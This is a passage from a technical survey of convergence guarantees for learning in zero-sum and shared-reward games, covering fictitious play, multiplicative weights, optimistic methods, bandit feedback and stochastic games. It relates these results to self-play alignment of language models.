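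Most zero-sum games are not purely Hamiltonian. Opposed rewards make the cross-derivatives antisymmetric, but the curvature of each payoff in the player's own parameters belongs to the symmetric part. A KL penalty adds such curvature and can make the players spiral inwards. Optimistic and extragradient methods instead counteract the rotation by estimating the next gradient. Researchers still use the decomposition to design algorithms. For example, *MultiLRSGA* (2026) corrects gradient steps with the antisymmetric part.

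### Which claims imply which

In any game, last-iterate convergence implies random-iterate convergence, which implies best-iterate convergence because the smallest gap cannot exceed the average gap. The converses can fail. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) studies a standard algorithm, optimistic multiplicative weights, on zero-sum games with two actions per player and an equilibrium that uses both. Across all these games, the smallest gap after T steps falls at least as fast as T to the power −1/6. No such common rate exists for the last iterate, and any common bound on the average gap can shrink no faster than 1/log T. The last iterate converges in each game, but it can take arbitrarily long. A good checkpoint may therefore appear early in a run, and the developer would have to measure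 gaps to find it.

In zero-sum games, random-iterate convergence also implies average-iterate convergence, because the gap is a convex function of the two policies, so the gap of the averages cannot exceed the average gap. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gap of the averaged policies equals the sum of the players' regrets divided by T. Low regret does not guarantee a small gap for the last iterate, however. In the opposed run above, the averages over the 100 steps are x = −0.04 and y = −0.12, with a gap of 0.16, while the final pair has a gap of 1.13. The averages are closer to the equilibrium because positions on opposite sides of it cancel out.

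Noise can drive players' policies away from an equilibrium. Engel and Piliouras (2023), in *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games*, added random disturbances to a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. With any amount of noise, players of matching pennies eventually spent almost all their time close to pure policies, although the equilibrium is to choose heads and tails with equal probability.

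With a shared reward, averaging can turn good policies into bad ones. Suppose that two players in the 10/2 coordination game spend 50 steps at A-A and then 50 at B-B. They earn 6 per step on average, and the pair of policies at every step has a gap of zero. Their averaged policies each choose A half the time, which earns 3 per step and has a gap of 4, because the players' choices fail to match half the time. Neither player has any regret, because always choosing A would have earned 500 over the run and each player earned 600. Vanishing regret guarantees only a "coarse correlated equilibrium", a joint record of play in which no player would have gained by committing to one policy in advance. The same loss can occur when a developer averages the policies from two runs that reached different equilibria.

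Whether a vanishing gradient implies an equilibrium depends on which parameters training adjusts. If it adjusts the action probabilities directly, each player's payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so a player can gain from a large change only if it can also gain from a small one. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) uses this property to prove that the policies in its preference game form an equilibrium wherever gradient ascent, constrained to valid probabilities, comes to rest. The argument fails for network weights, because networks produce probabilities through a function that is almost flat where the probability is near 0 or 1. Suppose each player of the 10/2 game has one weight θ and chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If one player chooses A with probability 0.999 and the other with probability 0.001, the gradients are only about 0.002 and 0.01 in size, but the Nash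 gap is almost 12.

Gradients have also collapsed in language-model training. SPIN trains a model to favour reference answers over answers from its own previous version. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw the size of SPIN's gradient fall from about 10,000 to about 0.0001, which they link to unstable training. A likely cause of the fall is SPIN's logistic loss, which becomes almost flat once the model separates the two kinds of answer by a wide margin.

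A flat reward curve is even weaker evidence. In the opposed xy run, the first player's payoff swings more and more widely but averages only 0.002 over the 100 steps, so a heavily smoothed plot would show a flat line at the value of the game even though the policies were moving away from equilibrium. With a shared reward, a flat curve shows that the team has stopped improving, but it may have stopped at B-B or be moving slowly past a saddle.

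### Average policies and averaged weights

The averaged policy in these theorems gives each completion the average of its probabilities over all the steps. Averaging a network's weights does not produce this policy. Suppose a network with two weights, a and b, chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ab)). With weights (3, 3) or (−3, −3), it chooses A more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but with the average of those weights, (0, 0), it chooses A half the time.

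A developer can reproduce the averaged policy exactly by storing every checkpoint and drawing one at random to write each completion. The same checkpoint has to write the whole completion. If one checkpoint writes only "heads" and another only "tails", drawing again at each word would produce mixtures that neither would write. With a shared reward, the two players also have to use checkpoints from the same step. In the 10/2 run, their average reward is 6 if they do this and 3 if they draw separately.

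Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, object that keeping past language models takes a lot of storage and computation at inference. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* proves a guarantee for a policy that draws a random checkpoint, but it lists the need to maintain several models as a limitation. Training one model to imitate this mixture of checkpoints would save storage, but imitation errors would weaken the guarantee.

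In practice, developers usually keep the last model. The general procedure for self-play alignment in *RSPO* (2025) returns the last policy, whereas the convergence theorem in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) concerns the average policy. Li and colleagues state in their abstract that self-play fine-tuning will converge to its equilibrium, but their theorem bounds the gap of the average policy and the average reward function. Their algorithm returns the last model, a mismatch they acknowledge as a limitation. The bound also shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so the three rounds in their main experiments reduce it by about 42 per cent from its value after one.

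Cai and colleagues point out that if a last-iterate guarantee has to hold only at a final step fixed in advance, an algorithm can satisfy it by cycling until the step before and then outputting the average of its iterates. They therefore require the guarantee to hold at every step.

### Measuring the Nash gap

Nobody can compute an exact best response to a large language model, but a developer can freeze one player and train an adversary against it. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) does this for board and card games, using reinforcement learning and search. The adversary may miss the best attack, so its gain is only a lower bound on what a best response would add to the gap. When one model plays both sides of a preference game, a single adversary is enough because both sides contribute equally. If the adversary wins 70 per cent of comparisons, it gains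 0.2 over an even split, so the gap is at least 0.4.

The bound can be close to the true gap or well below it. Against a random policy in Leduc poker, a small version of poker, the neural adversary of Timbers and colleagues found 86 per cent of the true gap. In a simplified no-limit Texas hold'em, it found 99 per cent against a random player but only 69 per cent against one that always called. An older method, built on a hand-written poker rule, found 65 per cent against the random player and 99 per cent against the one that always called. Neither method was reliably better, so a developer should try several adversaries and report the largest gain.

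Ordinary matches are a poor measure of exploitability. In Leduc poker, a strong program beat an agent trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method by 0.72 per game, but an opponent that exploited it perfectly would have won about 2.4. The trained agent was slightly more exploitable than random play. A policy's 50 per cent win rate against itself is uninformative, because symmetry guarantees it for every policy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always chooses rock breaks even against itself but loses every game to a player that always chooses paper.

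Training logs can't show whether two models have reached an equilibrium either. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* that estimating a pair's gap requires playing other actions, possibly very bad ones. Two models that only play each other never collect that evidence. *ApproxED* (2023) uses learned best responses during training to estimate the gap, then reduces that estimate. The resulting policies still need testing against new adversaries, because they may have adapted to the weaknesses of the ones used in training.

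With a shared reward, the developer can run the equivalent test by freezing one teammate and retraining the other to raise the common reward. This test cannot detect that a team has settled at B-B. To look for a better outcome, the developer has to retrain both models together or start new runs.

Whatever the test, a claim of convergence also has to specify whether the payoffs include the KL penalties, because many methods converge only to the equilibrium of the penalised game, as Wang and colleagues stress.

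The table sets out what each kind of evidence would allow a developer to say about a finished model.

| Evidence | Opposed rewards | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Last iterate's gap is at most ε | The final model secures the value minus ε against any opponent in the game | Neither final model can gain more than ε by changing alone |
| Average iterate's gap is at most ε | The mixture of checkpoints secures the value minus ε | The averaged policies are an approximate equilibrium, possibly a poor one |
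| Best iterate's gap is at most ε | Some checkpoint secures the value minus ε | At some checkpoint, neither model could gain more than ε alone |
| Each player's regret is at most ε per step | The mixture of checkpoints secures the value minus 2ε | No fixed policy would have earned either player more than ε extra per step |
| Gradients are close to zero | Tiny changes to the weights bring little gain | Tiny changes to the weights bring little gain |
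| Reward curve is flat | Nothing about the gap | The shared reward has stopped rising |
| A newly trained adversary or teammate gains g | The gap is at least g | The gap is at least g |
| A newly trained adversary or teammate gains nothing | This search found no weakness | This search found no improvement by one model alone |
| Model wins half its games against itself | Nothing | Does not apply |

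## What is guaranteed when the players' rewards are opposed?

In finite zero-sum games, simple learning rules provably lead to a Nash equilibrium, even when each player looks only at its own payoffs. The oldest theorems apply to the average of each player's policies over the course of learning, and guaranteeing the same for the last policy requires changing the learning rule. The theorems assume that each player can set the probability of every action directly, rather than through a network's weights.

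### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951. At each step, a player counts how often its opponent has chosen each action and then picks the action that does best against those frequencies. Wang (2025) shows in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* that two rock-paper-scissors players who both start with rock play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. After 900 steps, each has played rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. The Nash gap of these average policies is 0.044, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps. The gap of the current policies stays at 2, because at every step both players choose the same action with certainty and each could gain 1 by switching.

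Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average policies approach the set of equilibria in every finite zero-sum game, however the players break ties. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe a later proof by Christopher Harris, which uses a continuous-time version of fictitious play. Let x̄ and ȳ be the average policies, a the first player's best response to ȳ, and b the second player's best response to x̄. The gap is

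V = u(a, ȳ) − u(x̄, b).

As x̄ moves towards a and ȳ towards b, the first term changes at the rate u(a, b) − u(a, ȳ) and the second at the rate u(a, b) − u(x̄, b). The u(a, b) terms cancel, so V falls at a rate equal to V. An average over a long history moves slowly, however, so in actual playing time the gap shrinks like 1/t, a rate that *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) also credits to Harris.

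Fictitious play in separate steps can be far slower. If the players have m and n actions, Robinson's argument bounds the gap after t steps by a multiple of t^(−1/(m+n−2)). With ten actions each, halving this bound takes 2¹⁸ (about 260,000) times as many steps. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is t^(−1/2), as in rock-paper-scissors.

Daskalakis and Pan disproved the strong form of the conjecture in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). In their game, each player has n actions and the first player wins 1 if the two choices match. The gap shrinks only like t^(−1/n), but the construction depends on breaking ties in the least helpful way at each step. With a fixed tie-breaking order, the gap in the same game shrinks at Karlin's rate. Wang then found a game with ten actions per player in which no ties occur after the first step and the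 gap shrinks only like t^(−1/3). The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long time before moving to the next, and the links between copies cancel much of the progress.

In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) extended the idea by constructing, for every whole number k ≥ 2, games with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks like t^(−1/k), again without ties after the first step. They checked the construction with Lean, a proof-checking system. With 76 actions the rate is t^(−1/8), so halving the gap takes 256 times as many steps. No single power of t therefore bounds the gap in all zero-sum games. Nobody has a general description of the games for which Karlin's rate holds.

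In fictitious play, the players' average policies need not settle on one equilibrium. Suppose the first player's payoffs against the opponent's three actions are 1, 0 and 1/4 for its first action, and 0, 1 and 1/4 for its second. Any policy that plays the first action with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 is an equilibrium policy for this player. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proves that in games of this kind, if the player starts without prior beliefs, its average policy approaches the set of equilibrium policies but never converges to a point in it. The worst-case guarantee still holds, because every policy in the set secures the value of the game.

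### From low regret to a small Nash gap

Most later algorithms change their policies gradually, and their guarantees come from regret. Over a run of T steps with policies x_t and y_t, the players' regrets are

R₁ = max over x′ of Σ u(x′, y_t) − Σ u(x_t, y_t),

R₂ = Σ u(x_t, y_t) − min over y′ of Σ u(x_t, y′).

When we add them, the payoffs that the players actually received cancel:

R₁ + R₂ = max over x′ of Σ u(x′, y_t) − min over y′ of Σ u(x_t, y′).

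The payoff is linear in each player's policy, so the sum of u(x′, y_t) over the run equals T times u(x′, ȳ), where ȳ is the second player's average policy. In the same way, the sum of u(x_t, y′) equals T times u(x̄, y′). Dividing by T gives

(R₁ + R₂)/T = max over x′ of u(x′, ȳ) − min over y′ of u(x̄, y′) = gap(x̄, ȳ).

If each player's regret is at most ε per step, the gap of the average policies is at most 2ε. The players can use different algorithms and need not communicate. The proof requires opposed rewards, because with a shared reward the received payoffs would add up instead of cancelling.

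With KL penalties, a weaker form of the result holds. Each player's payoff in the equivalent zero-sum game is concave in its own policy and convex in the opponent's, instead of linear in each, so the gap is at most (R₁ + R₂)/T rather than equal to it.

### Multiplicative weights

The best-known algorithm with low regret is multiplicative weights. After each step, a player multiplies the probability of every action by a factor that grows with the payoff the action would have earned:

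x_{t+1}(a) = x_t(a) · e^(η u(a, y_t)) / Z_t.

Here η is the step size, and Z_t makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new policy also maximises the payoff against y_t, minus 1/η times the KL divergence from x_t, so the update amounts to one round of training with a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy.

To bound the regret, suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and compare the player with any fixed policy x′. The update rule gives

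KL(x′, x_t) − KL(x′, x_{t+1}) = η u(x′, y_t) − ln Z_t.

Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, shows that ln Z_t is at most η u(x_t, y_t) + η²/8. Substituting this and dividing by η gives

u(x′, y_t) − u(x_t, y_t) ≤ [KL(x′, x_t) − KL(x′, x_{t+1})]/η + η/8.

Summing over the run cancels the intermediate divergences, so the regret against x′ is at most KL(x′, x₁)/η + ηT/8. If the player starts with equal probability on all N actions, KL(x′, x₁) is at most ln N. The step size η = √(8 ln N/T) minimizes the resulting bound, which becomes √(T ln N/2).

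The bound depends on the number of actions, N, only through its logarithm, so it looks practical even for language models. For replies of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, ln N is about 11,500. To guarantee an average regret of at most 0.05, the bound requires T = 11,500/(2 × 0.05²), or about 2.3 million steps, with a step size of 0.2. The gap of the average policies is then at most 0.1. If both models use the same algorithm in a preference game, the average policy wins at least 45 per cent of comparisons against any opponent.

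But the bound limits the number of those steps, not the work in each one. Each step requires computing the expected payoff of all 10^5,000 replies against the opponent's current policy, so no developer could carry out even one step exactly.

Starting from a good reference model instead of equal probabilities can greatly reduce the number of steps. If the policies worth comparing against have a divergence of at most 50 from the reference model, 50 replaces 11,500 in the calculation, and 10,000 steps are enough. The guarantee then covers only deviations within that divergence, so it may not cover an opponent that produces text the reference model almost never writes.

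### Why the current policies cycle

The calculation that bounds the regret also shows why the current policies need not converge. Suppose the game has an equilibrium (x*, y*) in which both players use all their actions, as in matching pennies. Let D_t be the sum of the divergences KL(x*, x_t) and KL(y*, y_t). Each player is indifferent among its actions at this equilibrium, so the payoff equals the value of the game whenever either player uses its equilibrium policy. When we apply the identity for KL(x′, x_t) to both players, the terms with x* and y* therefore cancel, and the change in D_t is the sum of the two players' ln Z_t. This sum is never negative, by Jensen's inequality, so D_t never decreases. The current policies thus never get closer to the equilibrium by this measure, although the average policies converge. Plain gradient steps on the payoff xy spiral outwards for a similar reason.

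With infinitely small steps, D stays constant, and the policies circle the equilibrium, as Engel and Piliouras describe. In games without a fully mixed equilibrium, the players first stop using the actions that are not part of any equilibrium and then cycle among the rest.

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) shows that the problem extends beyond multiplicative weights. It studies a large family of continuous-time learning rules in which each player maximises its past payoffs minus a regulariser, a penalty that keeps the policy from jumping to one action. Almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence. This holds for every choice of regulariser, even if the two players use different ones.

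*Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) explains the recurrence by an analogy with mechanics. The total distance from equilibrium stays constant, like the energy of a frictionless pendulum, so the run remains in a bounded region. The dynamics also preserve volume, so a small cloud of starting points cannot shrink to a single point, and within a bounded region it must eventually overlap with its earlier position. An algorithm whose last iterate converges has to break this conservation, as friction does in a pendulum.

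### Extragradient and optimism

An extragradient method looks one step ahead. Each player takes a trial step, computes its gradient at the trial point, and then applies that gradient from its original position. With the payoff xy and a step size of 0.1, the trial point is (x + 0.1y, y − 0.1x). The actual step is therefore

x → x + 0.1(y − 0.1x) = 0.99x + 0.1y,

y → y − 0.1(x + 0.1y) = 0.99y − 0.1x.

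Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. After 100 steps the distance is about 0.61 times its starting value, whereas plain gradient steps would increase it to about 1.64 times that value. The pair still rotates by nearly 6 degrees per step, but the look-ahead also moves it slightly towards the equilibrium.

Extragradient needs two gradient computations per step. Optimistic methods need only one, because they use the previous gradient to predict the next. If g_t is the current gradient, the player moves along 2g_t − g_{t−1}, which extrapolates the latest change in the gradient. On the xy game, this method also shrinks the distance from the equilibrium to about 0.61 of its starting value in 100 steps. The optimistic version of multiplicative weights counts the latest payoffs twice. Fictitious play has a similar variant, Anticipatory Fictitious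 Play, in which each player responds to the opponent's past moves plus the move the opponent would make next.

Optimism also lowers regret when both players use it, because the opponent's policy changes slowly and the last payoffs predict the next ones well. Cai and colleagues give a bound of 4 ln N/T on the gap of the average policies after T steps when both players have N actions. In the language-model example, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes about 460,000 steps instead of 2.3 million, and reaching 0.01 takes 4.6 million instead of 230 million. Each step still needs the payoff of every reply.

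### Regularisation with a moving reference policy

A penalty for distance from a reference policy stops the players' strategies from cycling. Simple gradient methods then converge quickly, but to the equilibrium of the penalised game rather than the original one. Updating the reference policy corrects this error.

The xy game shows how. Suppose that each player pays a penalty of one quarter of its squared distance from a reference point, and that the reference point for the pair is (1, 0). At the penalised equilibrium both players' gradients are zero:

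y − 0.5(x − 1) = 0 and −x − 0.5y = 0.

The solution is x = 0.2 and y = −0.4, which is 0.447 from the true equilibrium at (0, 0), while the reference point was 1 away. With a step size of 0.1, 100 plain gradient steps cover about 99 per cent of the distance to this solution. If the players make (0.2, −0.4) their reference point and repeat the process, the distance to the true equilibrium shrinks by the same factor. After five rounds it is 0.018. A weaker penalty would bring each penalised equilibrium closer to the true one, but the players would take longer to reach it.

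For action probabilities, KL divergence replaces squared distance, and the players periodically reset the reference policy to their current one. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* applies this idea to language models.

Developers could instead keep the reference policy fixed and use a small penalty, but they then need to know the length of the run to choose the penalty's strength. Gradually reducing the penalty during the run removes that requirement but slows convergence.

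### Making the average the last policy

In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), Cai and colleagues found a different solution. Each player runs an ordinary algorithm internally but plays the running average of the policies that the algorithm has produced. The difficulty is that the algorithm needs to know how its actions would do against the opponent's latest internal policy, while the player observes payoffs only against the opponent's average. Linear payoffs make the missing information recoverable. If ū_t is the list of payoffs at step t, the payoffs against the opponent's latest internal policy are

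t ū_t − (t − 1) ū_{t−1}.

Each internal algorithm therefore learns exactly as it would in ordinary play, and the player now uses the average policy that the algorithm would have produced there.

The table gives the Nash gap, up to constant factors, for the main methods when players see the expected payoff of every action. Cai and colleagues report these rates, except the one for multiplicative weights, which follows from the bound above.

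| Method | What converges | Gap after T steps | Dependence on the number of actions N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Average policies | 1/√T | √(ln N) |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Average policies | 1/T | ln N |
| Extragradient or optimistic gradient | Last policies | 1/√T | A power of N |
| The same, with a fading pull towards the starting point | Last policies | 1/T | A power of N |
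| Fixed penalty, tuned to T | Policies at step T only | log T/T | ln N |
| Gradually shrinking penalty | Last policies | T^(−1/4), up to logarithms | Not given |
| Average-to-last reduction with optimistic multiplicative weights | Last policies | 1/T | ln N |

The last column matters most for language models, where ln N is about 11,500 and N is 10^5000. Optimistic gradient methods can also converge at an exponential rate, but the constant depends on the game and can be arbitrarily bad.

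The reduction has three limitations. Both players have to use it, because a player cannot recover the missing payoffs if its opponent is not playing an average. It requires payoffs that are linear in each policy, which excludes payoffs with a KL penalty. It also needs a running average of policies, so the problem of averaging neural networks remains. Extragradient and optimistic methods avoid that problem because they never form an average.

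### Learning from sampled rewards

In practice, a player sees only the reward for the action it chose, which is called bandit feedback. The average policies can still reach a gap of order t^(−1/2), the best rate that random sampling allows. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) proves that the last policies cannot match this rate if neither player sees what the other did.

The proof uses a game with two actions per player. The table shows the probability that the row player loses 1. The number ε is small, and the row player does not know its sign.

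| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Row 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The column player's only equilibrium policy is to choose each column half the time. Against that policy, each row loses half the time whatever ε is, so the row player can't learn anything about ε from its results. The row player's equilibrium policy depends on ε, so it can learn that policy only while the column player is away from equilibrium.

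If the column player's probabilities are off by δ, the row player needs about 1/(δε)² steps to determine the sign of ε. When only the average policies matter, δ can stay large, so the row player can detect an ε of about T^(−1/2) after T steps. When the current policies must have a small gap throughout, δ can be at most about ε, so the row player needs 1/ε⁴ steps and the rate is T^(−1/4). If only the expected gap must be small, occasional large deviations are acceptable, and the limit is T^(−1/3).

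The 2025 algorithms of Fiegel and colleagues reached the T^(−1/4) rate, but one required the players to share a random number so that they would explore at the same time, and the other needed a rough estimate of how long the run would last. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) removes both requirements by adding a regulariser that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero.

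Faster learning is possible if each player also sees the other's action. This is usual in self-play and preference learning, where one developer records both replies. Hait and colleagues proved a last-iterate rate of t^(−1/2) in this setting. Their algorithm estimates the payoff table from recorded play, solves the estimated game with the same kind of regulariser, and keeps each solution twice as long as the previous one, so it changes its policies only about log t times in t steps. Mixing the best current estimate with random exploration gives a slower rate of t^(−1/4).

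With d actions per player, the bound of Hait and colleagues is proportional to d²/√t. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) reduces this to √(d/t), up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on that rate in general. A player therefore needs roughly d/ε² observations to reach a gap of ε. However, for 100 actions and 95 per cent confidence, the settings prescribed for Zhang's algorithm make its first phase last more than a billion rounds, and that phase reduces the guaranteed gap only from 2 to 1. Zhang chose the constants to make the proof work, so actual performance may be much better.

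For language models, the factor d is a more basic obstacle than the constants. The number of steps grows with ln N when players see every payoff, but with the number of actions itself when they see only sampled rewards. This is because, in a general payoff table, a player cannot infer one action's reward from another's. A model could learn from far fewer samples only if similar replies earned similar rewards, which these theorems do not assume.

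### Games with states

A conversation or an agentic task takes many steps, so it can be modelled as a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The game moves between states. In a conversation, the state is the text so far. The current state and both players' actions determine the players' rewards and the probabilities of moving to each next state. Each player maximises its expected total reward, in which a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. Shapley proved that every finite zero-sum stochastic game has an equilibrium in which each player's action probabilities depend only on the current state.

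The regret proof does not carry over directly. The probability of a whole run of play is a product of the probabilities chosen in different states, so the payoff is no longer linear in a player's policy. The game in each state also changes during training, because the payoff of an action includes future rewards, which depend on what both players have learned to do in later states. If the players estimate their future rewards separately, their estimates may not sum to zero.

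Sayin and co-authors, whose work Ozdaglar and colleagues review, handle this by having players learn at two speeds. In each state, a player forms a belief about how its opponent acts and responds to that belief, as in fictitious play. It updates its estimates of future rewards much more slowly, so the game in each state stays nearly fixed while the players adapt to each other. Ozdaglar and colleagues report convergence to equilibrium in zero-sum stochastic games in each of three settings: when players know the rules and see each other's actions, when they see the actions but do not know the rules, and when they see only their own rewards. The players do not need to know that the game is zero-sum.

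Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2020) studied policy gradients, the method closest to ordinary reinforcement learning. Each player follows the gradient of its own reward, but one learns much more slowly than the other. The fast player then stays close to a best response, and the slow player in effect improves the payoff it can secure against its worst opponent. Arslantas, Yuceel and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, point out that this difference in speed is important to the convergence proof. Two copies of a model trained at the same rate would not meet this condition.

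Arslantas and colleagues instead prove convergence for players who differ in their step sizes, in how much they explore, and in whether they see the opponent's actions. Players who keep exploring reach only an approximate equilibrium. The proof requires an irreducible game, in which play can keep returning to every state, and, when the step sizes differ, a sufficiently small γ. Both assumptions fit language models poorly. Text only grows during a conversation, so a state can recur only if training starts a new conversation. A small γ also heavily discounts later rewards. At γ = 0.5, a judge's verdict after ten turns counts about a thousandth as much as an immediate reward. The theorem may therefore not cover long tasks, where developers would most want it to apply.

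## What is guaranteed when the players share one reward?

When players share a reward, a player that improves its own payoff also improves its partner's, so the reward rises as they learn. Simple proofs therefore show that learning reaches an equilibrium if the players take turns or move in small steps, but they do not show that the equilibrium is a good one. With opposed rewards, simple learning rules tend to cycle because one player's gain is the other's loss.

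### Improving one player at a time

Suppose two players start from any pair of actions and take turns, each switching only if the switch raises their common payoff. They can then never return to an earlier pair. There are finitely many pairs, so the switching must stop, and it can stop only where neither player gains by switching alone. That pair is an equilibrium in pure policies. *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) gives the same argument for every finite potential game, with the potential Φ in place of the common payoff.

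The number of pairs limits the number of switches, but two language models with 10^5000 possible completions each have 10^10,000 pairs. The limit is far lower if payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and a player switches only when it gains more than ε. Each switch then raises the common payoff by more than ε, so there are fewer than 1/ε switches, however many actions the players have. For ε = 0.05, the players make fewer than 20 switches before reaching a pair of policies from which neither can gain more than 0.05 by switching alone.

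The same limit holds with KL penalties if both models start at their reference models. The potential is then the shared reward minus both penalties, and it starts at 0 or above and never exceeds 1. But the limit applies only to the number of switches, and each switch may take a full training run of one model against a frozen partner.

### Small gradient steps

Players who follow gradients can move at the same time. Each player's gradient is its own part of the gradient of the common payoff in both players' parameters, so when both players take a step of the same size, they take one gradient step on a single function. Let g be the full gradient, and suppose that it changes by at most L times the distance moved. A step of size η then raises the common payoff by at least

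η|g|² − (L/2)η²|g|².

This lower bound is positive if η is below 2/L, so a payoff with sharper curvature requires smaller steps. With η = 1/L, the payoff rises by at least |g|²/(2L) per step. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the total rise over T steps is at most 1, so at some step |g|² is at most 2L/T. A gradient of size ε or less therefore appears within about 2L/ε² steps.

When the players adjust their action probabilities directly, a similar bound holds, with a correction that keeps the probabilities valid. The players are therefore at an equilibrium if no small permitted change increases the shared reward.

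### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of its partner's past actions, also converges. Monderer and Shapley (1996), in *Fictitious play property for games with identical interests*, proved this for every finite game that has the same best responses as a game with one common payoff, a class that includes all potential games. Like Robinson's theorem for opposed rewards, their result is about the average policies, but it covers any number of players, as Ozdaglar and colleagues state it.

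For two players, a short calculation shows why. Let x̄ and ȳ be the average policies after t steps, and let a and b be the best responses to them. The averages next move a fraction λ = 1/(t + 1) of the way towards a and b, which changes the common payoff of the average policies by

λ[u(a, ȳ) − u(x̄, ȳ) + u(x̄, b) − u(x̄, ȳ)] + λ²[u(a, b) − u(a, ȳ) − u(x̄, b) + u(x̄, ȳ)].

The first bracket is the Nash gap of the average policies. The second arises because both players move at once, and it is at least −2 if payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Over the run, the λ² terms have a finite sum, while the sum of the λ terms grows without limit. If the gap stayed above some positive number, the payoff would eventually exceed its maximum of 1. The gap also changes too slowly to keep rising back above any such number, so it goes to zero.

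The sum of the λ terms grows only like the logarithm of t, so this argument gives a very weak bound on speed. It guarantees only that the gap reaches 0.1 at some point in about the first 13 billion steps, and halving the target gap roughly squares the number of steps.

Fictitious play can be this slow. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023) constructs a family of shared-reward games whose payoffs form a spiral. This is the version with six actions per player.

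| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Players who start at the 1 in the bottom left corner and take turns responding to each other's current action reach the 11 in ten switches. Players using fictitious play follow the same path but first reach the 11 at about step 2.55 million, even if they break every tie in favor of the new action. They judge each action by the total it would have earned over the whole history. The current action has a large total, while the next one on the spiral starts at zero and catches up by only 1 per step. In the last stage, the players earn 10 for about 2.3 million steps before one of them switches.

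With n actions per player, Panageas and colleagues prove that the number of steps from this corner grows at least in proportion to 4^n((n/2 − 2)!)⁴, under any tie-breaking rule. For n = 20, that expression is about 3 × 10^30. The game's only equilibrium is the team optimum, so learning can be extremely slow even when no worse equilibrium exists.

### Moving at the same time, or too far

The potential argument fails if both players make large moves at once. Suppose two players in the 10/2 coordination game start at A-B, and each responds to the other's latest action. The first player switches to B and the second to A. Either switch alone would have raised the payoff, but together they leave it at 0. Both players switch back at the next step, and they keep swapping forever.

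Fictitious play can do the same without contradicting the theorem. Suppose the players receive a reward of 1 if they match on either action and 0 otherwise, and they start at A-B. They move to B-A, and A and B are then tied because each player has played both once. If the tie-breaking rule returns them to A-B every time, their average policies approach an equilibrium in which each chooses A half the time. That equilibrium has an expected reward of ½, but the players receive 0 at every step.

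Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps pointed out this problem in 1993. According to *Fictitious play in coordination games* (1999), players who remember the whole history almost surely learn to coordinate in games where a mismatch gives zero payoff, but players who remember only recent rounds may fail. The result relies on random tie-breaking. Berger (2005) notes that Brown's original version of fictitious play updated the players' beliefs one after the other instead of simultaneously. Alternating updates allow a much simpler convergence proof for most potential games, including those in which Φ only has to rise whenever the switching player's payoff does.

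Gradual learning rules can also overshoot. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, study two players who each choose one of two bins. Both receive a loss of 1 if they choose the same bin and ½ if they choose different ones. They learn by multiplicative weights with a large step size. At each step, each player multiplies the probability of choosing each bin by e^(−10c), where c is the bin's expected loss, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

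If both players start by choosing the first bin with probability 0.6, each is less likely to collide in the second bin, so both move towards it. The probability of choosing the first bin goes to 0.36, then 0.70, then 0.24, and eventually alternates between about 0.855 and 0.145. The players then collide about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they chose each bin with equal probability. With a step size one tenth as large, the same start leads to a probability of ½, which is an equilibrium.

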